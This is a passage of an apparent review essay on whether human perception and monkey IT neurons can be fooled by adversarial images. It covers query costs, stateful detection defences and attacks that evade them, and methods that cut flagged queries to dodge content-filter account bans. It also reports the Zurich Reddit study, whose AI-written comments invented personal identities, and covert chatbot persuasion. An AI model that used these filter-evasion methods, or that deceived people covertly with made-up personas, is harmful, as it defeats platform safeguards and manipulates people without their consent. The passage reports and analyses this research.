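But a new person also has different borders and a different gradient. Averaging the answers mostly cancels out these individual differences and leaves the attacker with the gradient of an average observer. The more people agree, the less the attacker loses by averaging. On the images of Reznik and colleagues, viewers agreed with one another 81% of the time. If all the disagreement were random, the attacker would need only about 1.6 times as many answers. But those images were at the borders of networks, and people probably agree less about images at their own borders.

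To look for disagreement, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, used an image generator to draw handwritten digits that one network classified as, for example, a 3 and another as a 7, or that a single network rated equally likely to be either. They kept 116,715 answers from 246 people, and more than half of the images clearly divided them. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) reports that images of facial expressions that were ambiguous to networks also divided people.

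Wei and colleagues then trained networks to predict people's answers. Training on everyone's answers improved accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Further training on one person's answers added about 5 points for that person, and it helped for 241 of the 246 people. So most of what the networks could learn about these digits was common to everyone, though with only about 475 answers per person, they may have missed much of how individuals differed.

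A second experiment showed that this individual part was large enough to use. Eighteen people each judged about 500 digits, and Wei and colleagues trained a network on each person's answers. They then made new digits meant to get one chosen answer from one person and a different one from another. The two people in a pair disagreed only 3 percentage points more often on the new digits than on the old ones, but when they disagreed, the disagreement went in the intended direction 12 points more often. These digits were ambiguous by design, so they are not adversarial examples, but the result shows that an attacker who averages over people loses information that would help against a particular person.

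An attacker who asks each person only one question also has no check trials for identifying careless participants, so their answers stay in the data. Wei and colleagues tested 400 people and excluded 154 of them based on check trials.

### Networks that remember their queries

Some engineers have given networks a memory of earlier queries to make them harder to attack. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) introduced the idea. Because an attacker has to send many similar images, the defence stores a compressed description of each query and compares every new query with those already stored. A series of near-duplicates is a sign that someone is building an adversarial example. The same paper introduces "query blinding", a class of attacks designed to get past such a defence.

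An attacker can also spread the queries over several accounts. *Blacklight* (2020) found that this made the first defence vulnerable, and proposed a replacement, also called Blacklight. According to *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), Blacklight keeps one shared record for all accounts and rejects any query too similar to an earlier one. It detects similar images by comparing fingerprints computed from overlapping pieces of each image. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that defences like this cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%.

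Attackers adapted again. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes attacks that adjust the direction and size of each step so that no two queries are similar enough to trigger the defence. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that a modified Boundary Attack also got past Blacklight. The defender can't just make the rule stricter, because harmless users also send similar images, such as stills from a security camera, that could look like an attack.

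Serial dependence also affects near-duplicates most, but a person gives a slightly biased answer where Blacklight gives no answer, so human memory is the weaker defence against a single session of queries. An attacker can counter both in much the same way, by making the queries less alike or spreading them out. However, if a defence keeps a separate record for each account, the attacker can also open a new account and query the same network with an empty history. Switching to a new volunteer clears the history too, but it also changes the brain being tested.

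For this reason, the changes that last longest give people the most protection. The pull of the last image, the bias from the last answer and slow drift would together add perhaps 20% to the number of answers the attacker needs, if the attacker randomizes and keeps checking the border. Internal noise already makes that number two or three times as large, so these effects lengthen the attack without blocking it. Learning and recognition can't be reversed in the same person, and the only sure way around them is to use new people. That is an obstacle to a long attack on a weakness that only one person has, but an attacker could look for a weakness that many people share by using thousands of volunteers who each answer once. If a well-designed search of that kind found nothing, that would be evidence against the kinds of shared weakness it could detect, but individual weaknesses could still exist.

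## Cost, fatigue, consent and ethics review

Using thousands of volunteers would be relatively inexpensive. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) paid online participants $8 to $15 an hour, depending on the task's expected difficulty. At three seconds an answer, each answer costs roughly one cent. The harder limits are that people get tired, can refuse or quit, and are protected by ethics rules that don't apply to networks.

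### The price of a million answers

| Answers | Working time | Pay at $8–$15 an hour | One volunteer, an hour every weekday | Online participants needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 hours 20 minutes | $67–$125 | 2 weeks | 105 |
| 100,000 | 83 hours | $670–$1,250 | 4 months | 1,042 |
| 1,000,000 | 833 hours | $6,700–$12,500 | 3 years 2 months | 10,417 |

The last column follows the design of Veerabadran and colleagues, who gave each online participant 104 trials. Eight were catch trials, easy questions used to check whether the person is paying attention, so each person gave 96 useful answers.

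The actual cost would be higher. Suppose the experimenter also pays for the catch trials and pays every participant in full, but has to discard as large a share of them as Wei and colleagues did. A million usable answers would then cost about $12,000 to $22,000. Participants who set their own pace may also take longer than three seconds per answer, and at ten seconds the cost would more than triple.

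A university laboratory could still afford this. If internal noise makes an attacker need two or three times as many answers, a million real answers give as much information as 330,000 to 500,000 noise-free ones. The cosine formula then gives about 0.8 in the full space of a 224 by 224 colour photograph. If differences between viewers added little extra noise, the experimenter would have a fairly accurate gradient for the average viewer, but only at one point on the border for one photograph.

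A crowd could also give a million answers within a month if an attack with 20 rounds recruited a new batch of people each day. One person would need more than three years to give as many. The price of trials therefore gives the access explanation little support, but the time it takes to question a single person gives it more.

### Tired and careless observers

Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people who watch for rare events start to miss more of them within about half an hour. Experimenters therefore keep sessions short. Skog and colleagues ran sessions of about ten minutes each.

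The experimenters themselves often give the most answers, as in the long experiments on depth and on faces. They are unusually patient, but they are poor targets for an attack because they know the experiment's purpose.

Inattention increases the number of answers an attacker needs. A volunteer who guesses between two options without looking is still right half the time, so guessing on a fraction g of trials reverses a fraction g/2 of the answers. By the rule for reversed answers, the attacker then needs 1/(1 − g)² times as many answers. Guessing on 5% of trials adds 11% to the number, guessing on 20% adds 56%, and guessing on half of them quadruples it. A second hour with a tired volunteer may therefore be much less useful than the first hour with a fresh one.

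Catch trials remove the worst participants. In most of the online experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues, a single wrong answer on a catch trial ended the session, and the researchers excluded that person's data. But a glance is enough to tell an ordinary dog from an ordinary cat, so a participant who only glances at each trial will pass, and may still be guessing when two pictures are nearly identical.

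An online worker who secretly uses an AI model to answer would be a bigger problem than a careless worker. The model might pass every catch trial, and the attacker would end up with an image that fools a network rather than a person.

### What the rules allow

The Common Rule is the main US federal regulation on research with people. It normally requires researchers to tell volunteers the study's purpose, length and foreseeable risks, and that they can stop at any time without penalty. A study is "minimal risk" if the expected harm or discomfort is no greater than that of daily life or routine medical and psychological tests. Brief, harmless experiments on adults who agree beforehand can be exempt from most of the regulation. Researchers may mislead participants about the purpose of such an experiment if the participants have agreed in advance that this might happen.

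The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows psychologists to deceive participants only if the expected value of the study justifies it and no design without deception would work. Psychologists must explain the deception by the end of data collection and let participants withdraw their data.

Consent and ethics rules would easily allow a session with slightly altered photographs of bananas, since the worst likely outcome is that a participant labels one a crocodile. The rules would still hinder a long search for an image that misleads people.

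If the experimenter explains the purpose, participants may look for the hidden object, such as a crocodile, and report what they think the experimenter wants. The experimenter can withhold the purpose until afterwards, but participants are no longer naive once they hear it. A new test would then need new people, which suits a crowd design much better than an attack on one person.

Participants' right to withdraw also disrupts an attack more than it disrupts an ordinary experiment. An experimenter who loses one of 30 participants still has 29, but an attacker who has spent two months measuring one person's border loses nearly everything if that person quits. If a volunteer has a 2% chance of quitting after each session, they have about an 18% chance of completing the 84 hour-long sessions needed for 100,000 answers. If someone also withdraws their data, deleting their answers doesn't remove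 the influence those answers had on the images that everyone else saw.

A programme of 84 sessions is hardly "brief" either, so it would probably need a fuller review than a five-minute online task.

### Errors of perception and changes of belief

Ethics boards approve experiments that mislead people about more than what an image shows. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the researchers obtained consent but did not tell participants whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. They didn't ask participants to guess either, because most took part in several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones. After the experiments in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), the researchers told participants who or what had tried to persuade them and gave them the correct answers to the quiz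 questions, where these were already known.

False beliefs call for more care because they can outlast the session. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the consent form warned that some information might be inaccurate, and everyone in the groups deliberately exposed to potentially false claims went through a structured correction before leaving. Someone who mistakes a banana for a crocodile needs no such correction, because the mistake ends when they look again. Distress is harder to reverse, since explaining how the experimenter caused it doesn't necessarily relieve it.

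An adaptive search also makes it harder for an ethics board to know what it is approving. The board can look at all the stimuli in an ordinary experiment beforehand, but in an attack the next stimulus doesn't exist until the participant has answered the last question. This matters little if every image must stay within one percent of an approved photograph, but a great deal if a model can generate whatever text or video gets a stronger reaction.

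A small change to the pixels can still have a harmful purpose. Veerabadran and colleagues leave open whether perturbations could make a face look more trustworthy. Someone who searched for a version of a politician's photograph that wins more trust could stay within a tiny perturbation budget and still be trying to change what people believe.

### When some queries cost more than others

Attackers of networks can face something similar to these limits when the target is a content filter. Uploading a harmless picture to a social network costs almost nothing, but uploading one that the filter recognizes as forbidden can get the account suspended. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore count two kinds of query:

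cost = (all queries × basic cost) + (flagged queries × extra cost of being flagged)

A query is flagged when the filter puts it in the forbidden class. Standard attacks make many flagged queries because they work at the border of that class. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reach a fixed perturbation size on ResNet-50, with the original label counted as forbidden. The RayS attack flips the signs of the perturbation in whole rectangles.

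| Attack | Perturbation reached | All queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | L2 of 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| HopSkipJump | L2 of 10 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| RayS | L-infinity 8/255 | 328 | 244 (74%) |

Debenedetti and colleagues reduce the number of flagged queries by changing how the attacker searches for the border. In a binary search, about half the queries land on the forbidden side and are flagged. Their attacker instead starts on the permitted side and moves towards the original picture in small steps until a query is flagged. That query shows where the border is, so each search needs only one flagged query.

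Against a commercial detector of sexual images, this reduced the flagged queries RayS needed from 172 to 79 but raised the total from 225 to 311. An attacker who abandons each account after seven violations, when Facebook imposes its first one-day restriction, would need about 12 accounts instead of 25. The tradeoff is much worse for attacks that minimize the L2 norm, where the versions with the fewest flagged queries needed 350 to 1,420 times as many queries in total.

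Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, point out that harmless queries also add up. By their estimate, a million harmless posts would use up about 400 accounts on X because of its daily posting limit, while the 100 accompanying flagged posts would use up only ten. Their attack can count a flagged query as any number c of harmless ones, and each step of its search covers 1/(c + 1) of the remaining interval. With c = 1 this is ordinary binary search, and as c grows it approaches the small steps of Debenedetti and colleagues. When c is 1,000, the weighted query total for binary search is about 2.5 times that for this method. The attacker also moves the nudges slightly to the permitted side of the border and gives the rarer flagged answers more weight. In some settings, the full method improved on earlier attacks by up to 40%.

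A volunteer who recognizes the original photograph can't forget it afterwards, so recognition is the equivalent of a flagged query. An attacker could approach the border from the unrecognizable side, as these methods do, and replace the volunteer after each recognition. But every other trial still takes three seconds. The version of HopSkipJump with the fewest flagged queries would need more than a million harmless ones, or over 900 hours of answers. Salmani and colleagues' compromise between the two kinds of query suits people better. If recruiting and instructing a new volunteer takes five minutes, each recognition uses about as much time as 100 ordinary answers, and the attacker can set c to 100.

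### Experiments on people who never volunteered

A company that runs a website can avoid most of these limits. It doesn't need to pay its users for answers, because they respond to its content anyway, and it can change what they see without asking. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Informed consent in social media research* (2014), Google once ran 41 experiments to find which shade of blue made people click on more advertisements. Experiments like this typically fall outside the Common Rule because the company isn't trying to contribute to general knowledge. A company can therefore attract more ethical criticism for publishing an experiment than for keeping the results private.

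For one week in January 2012, Facebook used an algorithm to remove posts with positive or negative words from the news feeds of about 690,000 people, according to Discover's *Facebook Experiments on Users, Faces Blowback*. *Emotional Contagion*, part of the social research textbook Bit by Bit, reports that people who saw fewer negative posts then used slightly more positive words and slightly fewer negative ones. In 2014, critics objected that users had agreed to nothing beyond Facebook's terms of service, and that no outside body had properly reviewed the study. The journal published an expression of concern. Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019) report in *Unexpected expectations* that Facebook and the lead author apologized, and that the backlash had surprised the company, the researchers and the journal.

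University researchers have also experimented on platform users without consent. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments that Reddit later allowed the moderators to release. For each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies and compared them, and the team posted the winner. Some replies used a model's guesses about the reader's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the reader's earlier posts. In 43% of the comments, the AI claimed an identity or experience of its own.

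The design resembles a transfer attack because the system used a model in place of the reader to choose among the 16 replies, and the reader saw only the chosen one. The researchers also trained one model on past comments that had changed someone's mind, so it was a surrogate fitted to people's responses.

The invented identities caused much of the anger. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter among them. The researchers said that telling people about the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that they had checked every comment for harm. The university judged the risks "minimal", while the information scientist Casey Fiesler called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The Decoder's *Researchers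 used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* quotes a prompt in which the researchers falsely told the AI that the users had given informed consent.

Ethics review did not prevent any of this. Swissinfo reports that the researcher presented the project to a faculty ethics committee in April 2024, as one of four tests. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the committee made recommendations that the team did not follow, and that the university later promised stricter reviews. The lead researcher received a formal warning. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reports that Reddit banned the accounts and considered legal action, and that the university said the results would not be published.

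The team's draft estimated that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, according to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*. That estimate relies on a token that users award in public when a comment changes their view, which is weak evidence of what they believed a week later.

### What months of access can achieve

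Researchers can study covert persuasion with consent. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. Participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot looked for natural openings to argue against each user's view on universal basic income. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, whereas one openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36.

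The covert approach failed partly because the chatbot raised the topic in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. Users also rated this version as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Long access to people was therefore not enough to produce a large effect.

But this only weakly tests Sohl-Dickstein's warning about media made for one person's brain, because the chatbot followed a fixed instruction and nobody optimized its arguments using each user's reactions. He says he sometimes scrolls through Twitter for two hours straight, although its algorithm only rearranges existing content. He worries that a system that generates new content from his online history could leave him addicted or outraged, or make him buy a particular brand of soda.

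The worry is reasonable because such a system could collect a lot of data. A user who scrolls for two hours a day and sees one post every three seconds produces 2,400 reactions a day, or about 72,000 a month. An experimenter who sees a volunteer for an hour each weekday would need about three months to collect that many at the same rate. The platform can also continue for years, and the user doesn't have to agree to each session.

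None of this shows that people are vulnerable to small perturbations. Google measured engagement, Facebook measured emotional language, and the Zurich team and Velez and colleagues measured persuasion. They changed colours, posts and arguments that people could plainly see or read. An effect in such an experiment, strong or weak, would be little evidence of whether a one-percent change to a photograph of bananas can make someone see a crocodile.

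A platform could test perception more directly by adding a tiny perturbation to a picture for half its users and asking everyone the same two-choice question about it. With 690,000 people, it could detect a shift of about a third of a percentage point in their answers. Veerabadran and colleagues warn that an effect too weak to matter for one person can still be reliable across a population. If a company ran this test for its own purposes, the test would probably not count as research under the Common Rule, and outsiders might never learn the result.

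## Attacks on single neurons in the monkey visual system

Neuroscientists can implant electrodes in a monkey's brain and record how its neurons respond to a perturbed picture, whereas even a platform with 690,000 users records only what they do on the screen. Attacks on object recognition usually target the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognize objects. Guo and colleagues loosely compare IT cortex to the network layer just before the one that outputs the label.

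Recording from neurons gives an attacker far more information per query than a person's key press does, though it doesn't supply a gradient. Guo and colleagues showed each picture for 100 milliseconds, followed by 100 milliseconds of grey, and the monkey only had to keep its eyes still. At that rate, 20,000 presentations take little more than an hour of screen time, whereas a volunteer who answers every three seconds would need about 17 hours. Each presentation also produces a graded response, the number of spikes, at many electrodes at once. The attacker still lacks white-box access, because the responses are noisy and the neurons adapt.

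### Images made to order for neurons

Two teams showed in 2019 that they could design images to drive chosen neurons. *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, 2019) used a network as a surrogate for V4, an intermediate visual area, to synthesize images that made V4 sites fire more than they naturally do. *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) used the neuron's own responses instead of a surrogate. The experimenters showed a monkey 40 synthetic images, kept the ten that an IT neuron responded to most strongly, and mutated and recombined the set to make 30 more. After up to 250 generations, which took one to three hours, the response to the synthetic images had changed significantly in 45 of 46 experiments, nearly always upwards.

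The second method is essentially a score-based attack with up to 10,000 queries. But neither team had to keep the image close to an original photograph, so they could not say how small a change would have been enough.

### Six days with 21 sites

Guo and colleagues added a perturbation budget. They recorded from 21 sites in IT, where a site is an electrode that picks up the activity of several neighbouring neurons. They define a site's sensitivity at a photograph x as the largest change in its response that any perturbation within the budget can cause:

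s(x, ε) = max |r(x) − r(x + δ)|, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here r is the number of spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the picture appears, and the budget is an L2 norm. They average s over many photographs and divide the average by the standard deviation of the site's responses to clean photographs. A result of 1 means the perturbation changes the response by as much as the site's responses typically differ from their average. Dividing also removes the units of measurement, so a neuron's spikes can be compared with the output of a network unit.

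To look for the largest change, they repeated the following steps on each of six days.

1. Take a surrogate with one output for each site. On the first day this was a robustified ResNet-50 with random connections to the 21 outputs, so it contained no information about this monkey.
2. For each site and photograph, follow the surrogate's gradient for 100 steps, once to raise the response and once to lower it. Keep the perturbation with the larger predicted effect.
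3. Show the monkey the clean and perturbed pictures in random order, at least twice each, in a session of about five hours.
4. Refit the whole surrogate to the recorded responses, and use it to attack new photographs the next day.

Refitting the surrogate on perturbed pictures probably matters a great deal. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, explain why a surrogate can predict neurons well and still be useless for controlling them. Natural photographs contain little high-contrast fine detail, so a surrogate can weight such detail much too heavily without making worse predictions. An attacker who follows the surrogate's gradient then adds exactly that detail, and the real neuron doesn't respond to it. When the experimenter shows the monkey the failed attack and refits the surrogate, the new data reveal the error.

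By the last day, the sites were about ten times less sensitive than units of an ordinary ResNet-50, whose responses could change by more than ten standard deviations under the same perturbation budgets. But the sites were slightly more sensitive than units of two networks trained to resist L2 perturbations of size 3. Every site responded more strongly as the budget grew, so the average did not depend on a few unusual neurons.

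| L2 budget | Average change per value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26% | the effect on neurons grew 2.7-fold as the surrogate improved; viewers noticed the change at close to chance |
| 2.5 | 0.64% | at one example site, disliked pictures drew as strong a response as liked ones |
| 4.0 | 1.0% | the same, as an average over 17 sites |
| 10 | 2.6% | disliked pictures drew 310 spikes a second, against 216 for the best-liked categories |

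The example site responded strongly to pressure gauges and weakly to dogs, until a perturbation of about 2.5 made it respond to dogs as if they were gauges. Guo and colleagues write that slightly more than 2.5 was enough on average, but their figure caption gives 4.0, with a standard deviation of 1.6 between sites. Even 4.0 is striking because it is about the most that the crocodile conjecture's budget allows for the image as a whole, although Guo and colleagues did not limit how much any single value could change. At a budget of 10, the pictures that drove a site hardest usually didn't resemble its preferred category.

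To test whether people could see the changes, Guo and colleagues flashed pairs of pictures to 50 online participants, for 100 milliseconds each, and asked whether the two were completely identical. At a budget of 1, participants were right 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were paying attention, since they got 97% right when the pair showed two different photographs. But the 51% applies only to the smallest budget, and longer viewing might have helped participants see the changes.

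### Why the neurons are probably more sensitive than measured

Sensitivity here is a maximum over all perturbations, so finding a stronger perturbation can only raise the estimate. For the network units, Guo and colleagues followed the true gradient and kept the best of 100 attempts. For the monkey neurons, they had only the perturbations generated with the surrogate, so they almost certainly missed some stronger ones. Their sensitivity figures for IT are therefore lower bounds, and the gap to an ordinary network is at most the reported factor of ten.

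Guo and colleagues also averaged the changes in a site's response cautiously. They counted a change as positive if it went in the direction that the previous day's surrogate had predicted, and as negative if it went the other way. Noise then cancels out on average, whereas averaging absolute differences would make a site look sensitive even if its recordings differed only because of noise. However, every real change that the surrogate predicted in the wrong direction lowers the result.

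The 2.7-fold growth at a budget of 1 came from increasing the surrogate's training data from 20,000 to 100,000 samples. If every further fivefold increase had the same effect, an attacker would need about four million samples, or seven months of daily sessions, to gain another factor of ten and reach the sensitivity of an ordinary network. This estimate extrapolates from two data points, and the gains could easily stop long before then.

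These results give some support to both explanations. Better access made the neurons look more fragile, as the access explanation predicts. But the best attack built from five days of data was still about ten times weaker than an attack with the same budget on an ordinary network. In the measurements made so far, IT neurons are about as robust as the units of a robustified network.

### Steering ten sites at once

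Guo and colleagues altered activity at one site at a time, without controlling what happened at the others. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, tried to produce a chosen pattern across several sites without changing the rest of the activity. They hope that subtle changes to what people see could one day benefit those people by altering their brain states.

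Each experiment took two days. On the first, they recorded the responses of about ten reliable sites to at least 10,000 photographs, each shown twice. Overnight they fitted a robustified ResNet-50 to the data and computed perturbations for 50 new photographs. On the second day they showed the clean and perturbed versions about 40 times each. They ran six experiments in three monkeys.

The activity of ten sites at any moment is a point in a ten-dimensional space, and the experimenters try to move it in a chosen direction. They measure the shift in standard deviations of the natural responses, and a site's normal range spans about four. When they tried to raise the activity of just one site out of seven, with three different sites as the target, the target's activity shifted by 3.5 to 5.4 standard deviations. One of these sites fired 54 to 294 times a second for ordinary photographs and averaged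 514 for the perturbed ones.

For patterns that involved several sites, the average shift was 2.7 standard deviations. This average may be slightly inflated, because in three of the four experiments Gaziv and colleagues mostly chose directions that the surrogate predicted would be easy. The size of the shift depended heavily on the direction, and the surrogate predicted the ranking of directions fairly well.

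Gaziv and colleagues report that the intended shift exceeded the unintended one by 2.6 to 1, but they first divide the unintended shift by the square root of the number of other directions. With ten sites, there are nine other directions, so the divisor is 3. The total unintended shift was therefore roughly 3.1 standard deviations, slightly more than the intended one. Much of the unintended shift pointed in different directions for different photographs, so averaging over the photographs improved the ratio to 4.9 to 1. A brain area that combined information over a second or two would similarly reduce the unintended shift, but the intended shift would remain.

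The eyes normally jump to a new spot several times a second. To imitate this, Gaziv and colleagues photographed 12 scenes with a smartphone, cut eight pieces out of each, and showed the monkeys the pieces in a fixed order for about 180 milliseconds each. As targets they used the columns of the MIT logo, drawn as 11 patterns of activity across six sites. The logo was recognizable in the recordings, and the average shift was 2.9 standard deviations, compared with 3.2 under the usual laboratory conditions. But the monkeys did not choose where to look. If the eyes moved freely, an attacker would have to compute each perturbation before the gaze moved on. Using a single perturbation for all pictures would avoid this problem, but the surrogate predicted that it would have no net effect.

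The surrogate also predicted bigger shifts and smaller side effects than occurred in the monkeys. Gaziv and colleagues investigated this with a simulated monkey, whose "neurons" were units of the same network used as the surrogate. Even with as much data as all of ImageNet, the ratio of intended to unintended effects was only a fifth of what the surrogate had predicted. So even if the rest of the surrogate is a perfect model of the brain, an attacker can lose most of the precision just in fitting its outputs to the recorded neurons. This is another reason to think today's results understate what full access would allow.

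### Faces that changed for neurons and people

The monkeys in these two experiments only had to look, so nobody knows what they thought the pictures showed. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues had earlier tested both neurons and human viewers in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (2020), though with much larger changes to the images. They fitted a surrogate model to 22 face-selective neurons in one monkey, then altered photographs of human faces until the model predicted the response pattern that monkey faces evoke.

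At the largest change, which averaged 11% of the brightness range, online participants called 64% of these faces monkeys. They had at least a second to look and unlimited time to answer. General distortions of the same size, such as blur or noise, fooled them at most 14% of the time. Adversarial images computed on a group of 14 ordinary networks, without any data from neurons, had almost no effect on people or on monkey neurons. The surrogate fitted to 22 neurons produced more effective images than those networks did, even though it was a mediocre model of the neurons.

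It is less clear whether the participants made a mistake. Guo and colleagues object that budgets this large allow part of another object to be pasted into the picture, in which case "monkey" may be a fair description. Yuan and colleagues tested a simple version of this and found that the surrogate's perturbations worked better than blending a human face with the most similar monkey face. In two easier tasks, however, blending worked best. Participants called random texture a face 94% of the time after the experimenters had faintly mixed one in, but those pictures did contain a face.

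Yuan and colleagues also compared how large a change an attack needs to succeed half the time. The mean squared change was over 100 times as large for people as for networks. Because that measure squares every change, the perturbations themselves were only about 11 to 19 times as large. They point out that even this probably exaggerates the difference, because they had the networks' exact gradients but only a rough substitute for the viewers'.

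With these large changes, pictures that shifted the neurons' responses towards the new category also tended to fool people, about as consistently as the differences between individual viewers allowed. If anything, people were easier to fool. Participants labelled 64% of the altered human faces as monkeys, while a classifier trained on the recorded neurons labelled only 19% as monkeys, although the neurons came from monkeys and the participants were human.

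### Sensitive neurons, steady behaviour

The conflict appears at small perturbation budgets, where a site's preference can switch from gauges to dogs while people can barely see that the image has changed. Guo and colleagues call this an apparent paradox and suggest that visual behaviour may be less robust than is generally assumed, or that some unknown mechanism, in IT or downstream, corrects the errors.

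Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, reply that there is no paradox. A monkey seeing a dog while its "gauge neurons" fire would be strange only if a few such neurons determined what the monkey sees. Since the monkey presumably still saw a dog, they argue, IT must spread information about categories over many neurons. They add that, in both brains and networks, robust parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system.

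The general point is correct, and it limits what anyone can conclude from 21 sites. But the argument relies heavily on the word "presumably", because nobody tested what the monkey saw. The activity of single IT neurons is also related to what a monkey decides. In *Modulation of neural responses in inferotemporal cortex*, Liu and Jagadeesh (2008) had monkeys classify a blend of two photographs, with rewards given at random so that neither answer was right. The monkeys' interpretation changed between sessions, and the responses of individual neurons changed with it. The monkeys' expectations may have changed the neurons' responses, though, rather than the neurons influencing the interpretation.

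If the decision depends on many neurons, it also matters how their activity is combined. Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015), in *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates*, could account for human object recognition with a weighted sum over about 60,000 IT neurons. Such a sum would average out an error in one neuron, but it might not protect against an attack on the sum itself.

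Suppose that all 60,000 neurons have equal weights and that each responds slightly more to cats than to dogs, by a tenth of its standard deviation. Take the effect of moving one neuron by one standard deviation as one unit. The gap between an average cat and an average dog is then 6,000 units, and an attacker who moves a single neuron by one standard deviation has covered 1/6,000 of it. What the same budget can do to the sum depends on how similar the neurons' weaknesses are:

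- If each neuron is sensitive to its own unrelated pattern of pixels, the attacker has to divide the budget among 60,000 patterns. Each neuron moves by 1/√60,000, or 0.004, standard deviations. The sum moves by 245 units, which is 4% of the gap.
- If all the neurons are sensitive to the same pattern, the whole budget works on all of them. The sum moves by 60,000 units, ten times the gap.

Averaging across neurons makes the decision robust only if the neurons are more alike in what they normally respond to than in which perturbations disrupt their responses. The results of Gaziv and colleagues suggest that these weaknesses are at least partly separate, since they could change the response at one site by several standard deviations with much smaller effects on its neighbours. But they searched for perturbations that would leave the neighbours unaffected. Someone trying to change behaviour would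 search for a perturbation that pushes as many neurons as possible towards the wrong answer, and the tests on about ten sites don't show how well that would work on 60,000.

Robustified networks suggest that averaging over many units is not enough to prevent attacks. These networks also compute a label from weighted sums, over 2,048 units in ResNet-50, and their units are slightly less sensitive than the IT sites. Attackers can still fool them on many photographs. If the brain read out IT in the same way, people would be about as easy to fool as those networks.

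The brain might do better by actively correcting errors. Guo and colleagues stopped counting spikes 170 milliseconds after each picture appeared, so they would have missed any later correction. Experiments in which researchers stimulate IT directly hint at something like this. Monkeys are worst at noticing the stimulation when the screen is blank, and *How does the macaque brain detect optogenetic perturbation of inferotemporal neurons?* considers whether connections within IT suppress disturbances when little else is active. That would be a kind of error correction, but it would help least when a photograph is on the screen.

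Stimulation experiments also show that activity in IT affects what monkeys report. In *Model-guided microstimulation steers primate visual behavior*, Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) used a network to choose which electrode to stimulate while two monkeys decided which of two images a picture matched. The current shifted their choices, and the correlation between the size of the shift and the network's predictions was 0.53. However, a pulse of current activates many neighbouring neurons together, which a perturbed photograph may not do.

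Behaviour may still be fragile. The 51% detection rate counts against this for the perturbations that Guo and colleagues made, since a viewer who saw a dog turn into a gauge would have reported a difference. But they designed each perturbation to change the response at one site in one monkey, not to change anyone's decision. They propose running the same loop on behaviour, with daily refitting. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, report that images designed using networks can strongly alter human perception, but they did not record from the viewers' neurons. Surgeons rarely implant electrodes in healthy people, so researchers who want a surrogate for the human visual cortex usually fit it to brain scans, as *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) does.

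*Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception* (Shahbazi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest thing to an adaptive attack on a monkey's own reports. The experimenters trained two monkeys to report whether a flash of light had just activated about a cubic millimetre of their inferior temporal (IT) cortex, which had been made sensitive to light. In every trial, an image generator briefly distorted the picture on the screen, and a second program learned which distortions made the monkeys report a flash that had never happened. Random distortions caused this mistake on about 3 to 6% of trials. The search continued until a family of related images caused it on more than 60%.

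The search used only yes-or-no answers, without a gradient or a surrogate model of the brain. A typical search began with 10,000 to 30,000 trials and then needed another 1,000 to 5,000 presentations of optimized images. Shahbazi and colleagues repeated the whole search from the same starting picture, taking about 17 working days each time, and got similar images. A patient attacker can therefore find images that reliably mislead a living observer despite noise and learning. But the monkeys were looking for one particular distortion, and the images that fooled them were visibly distorted, so the search provides little evidence about what a one-percent change could do.

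## Brain-scan models as substitutes for missing gradients

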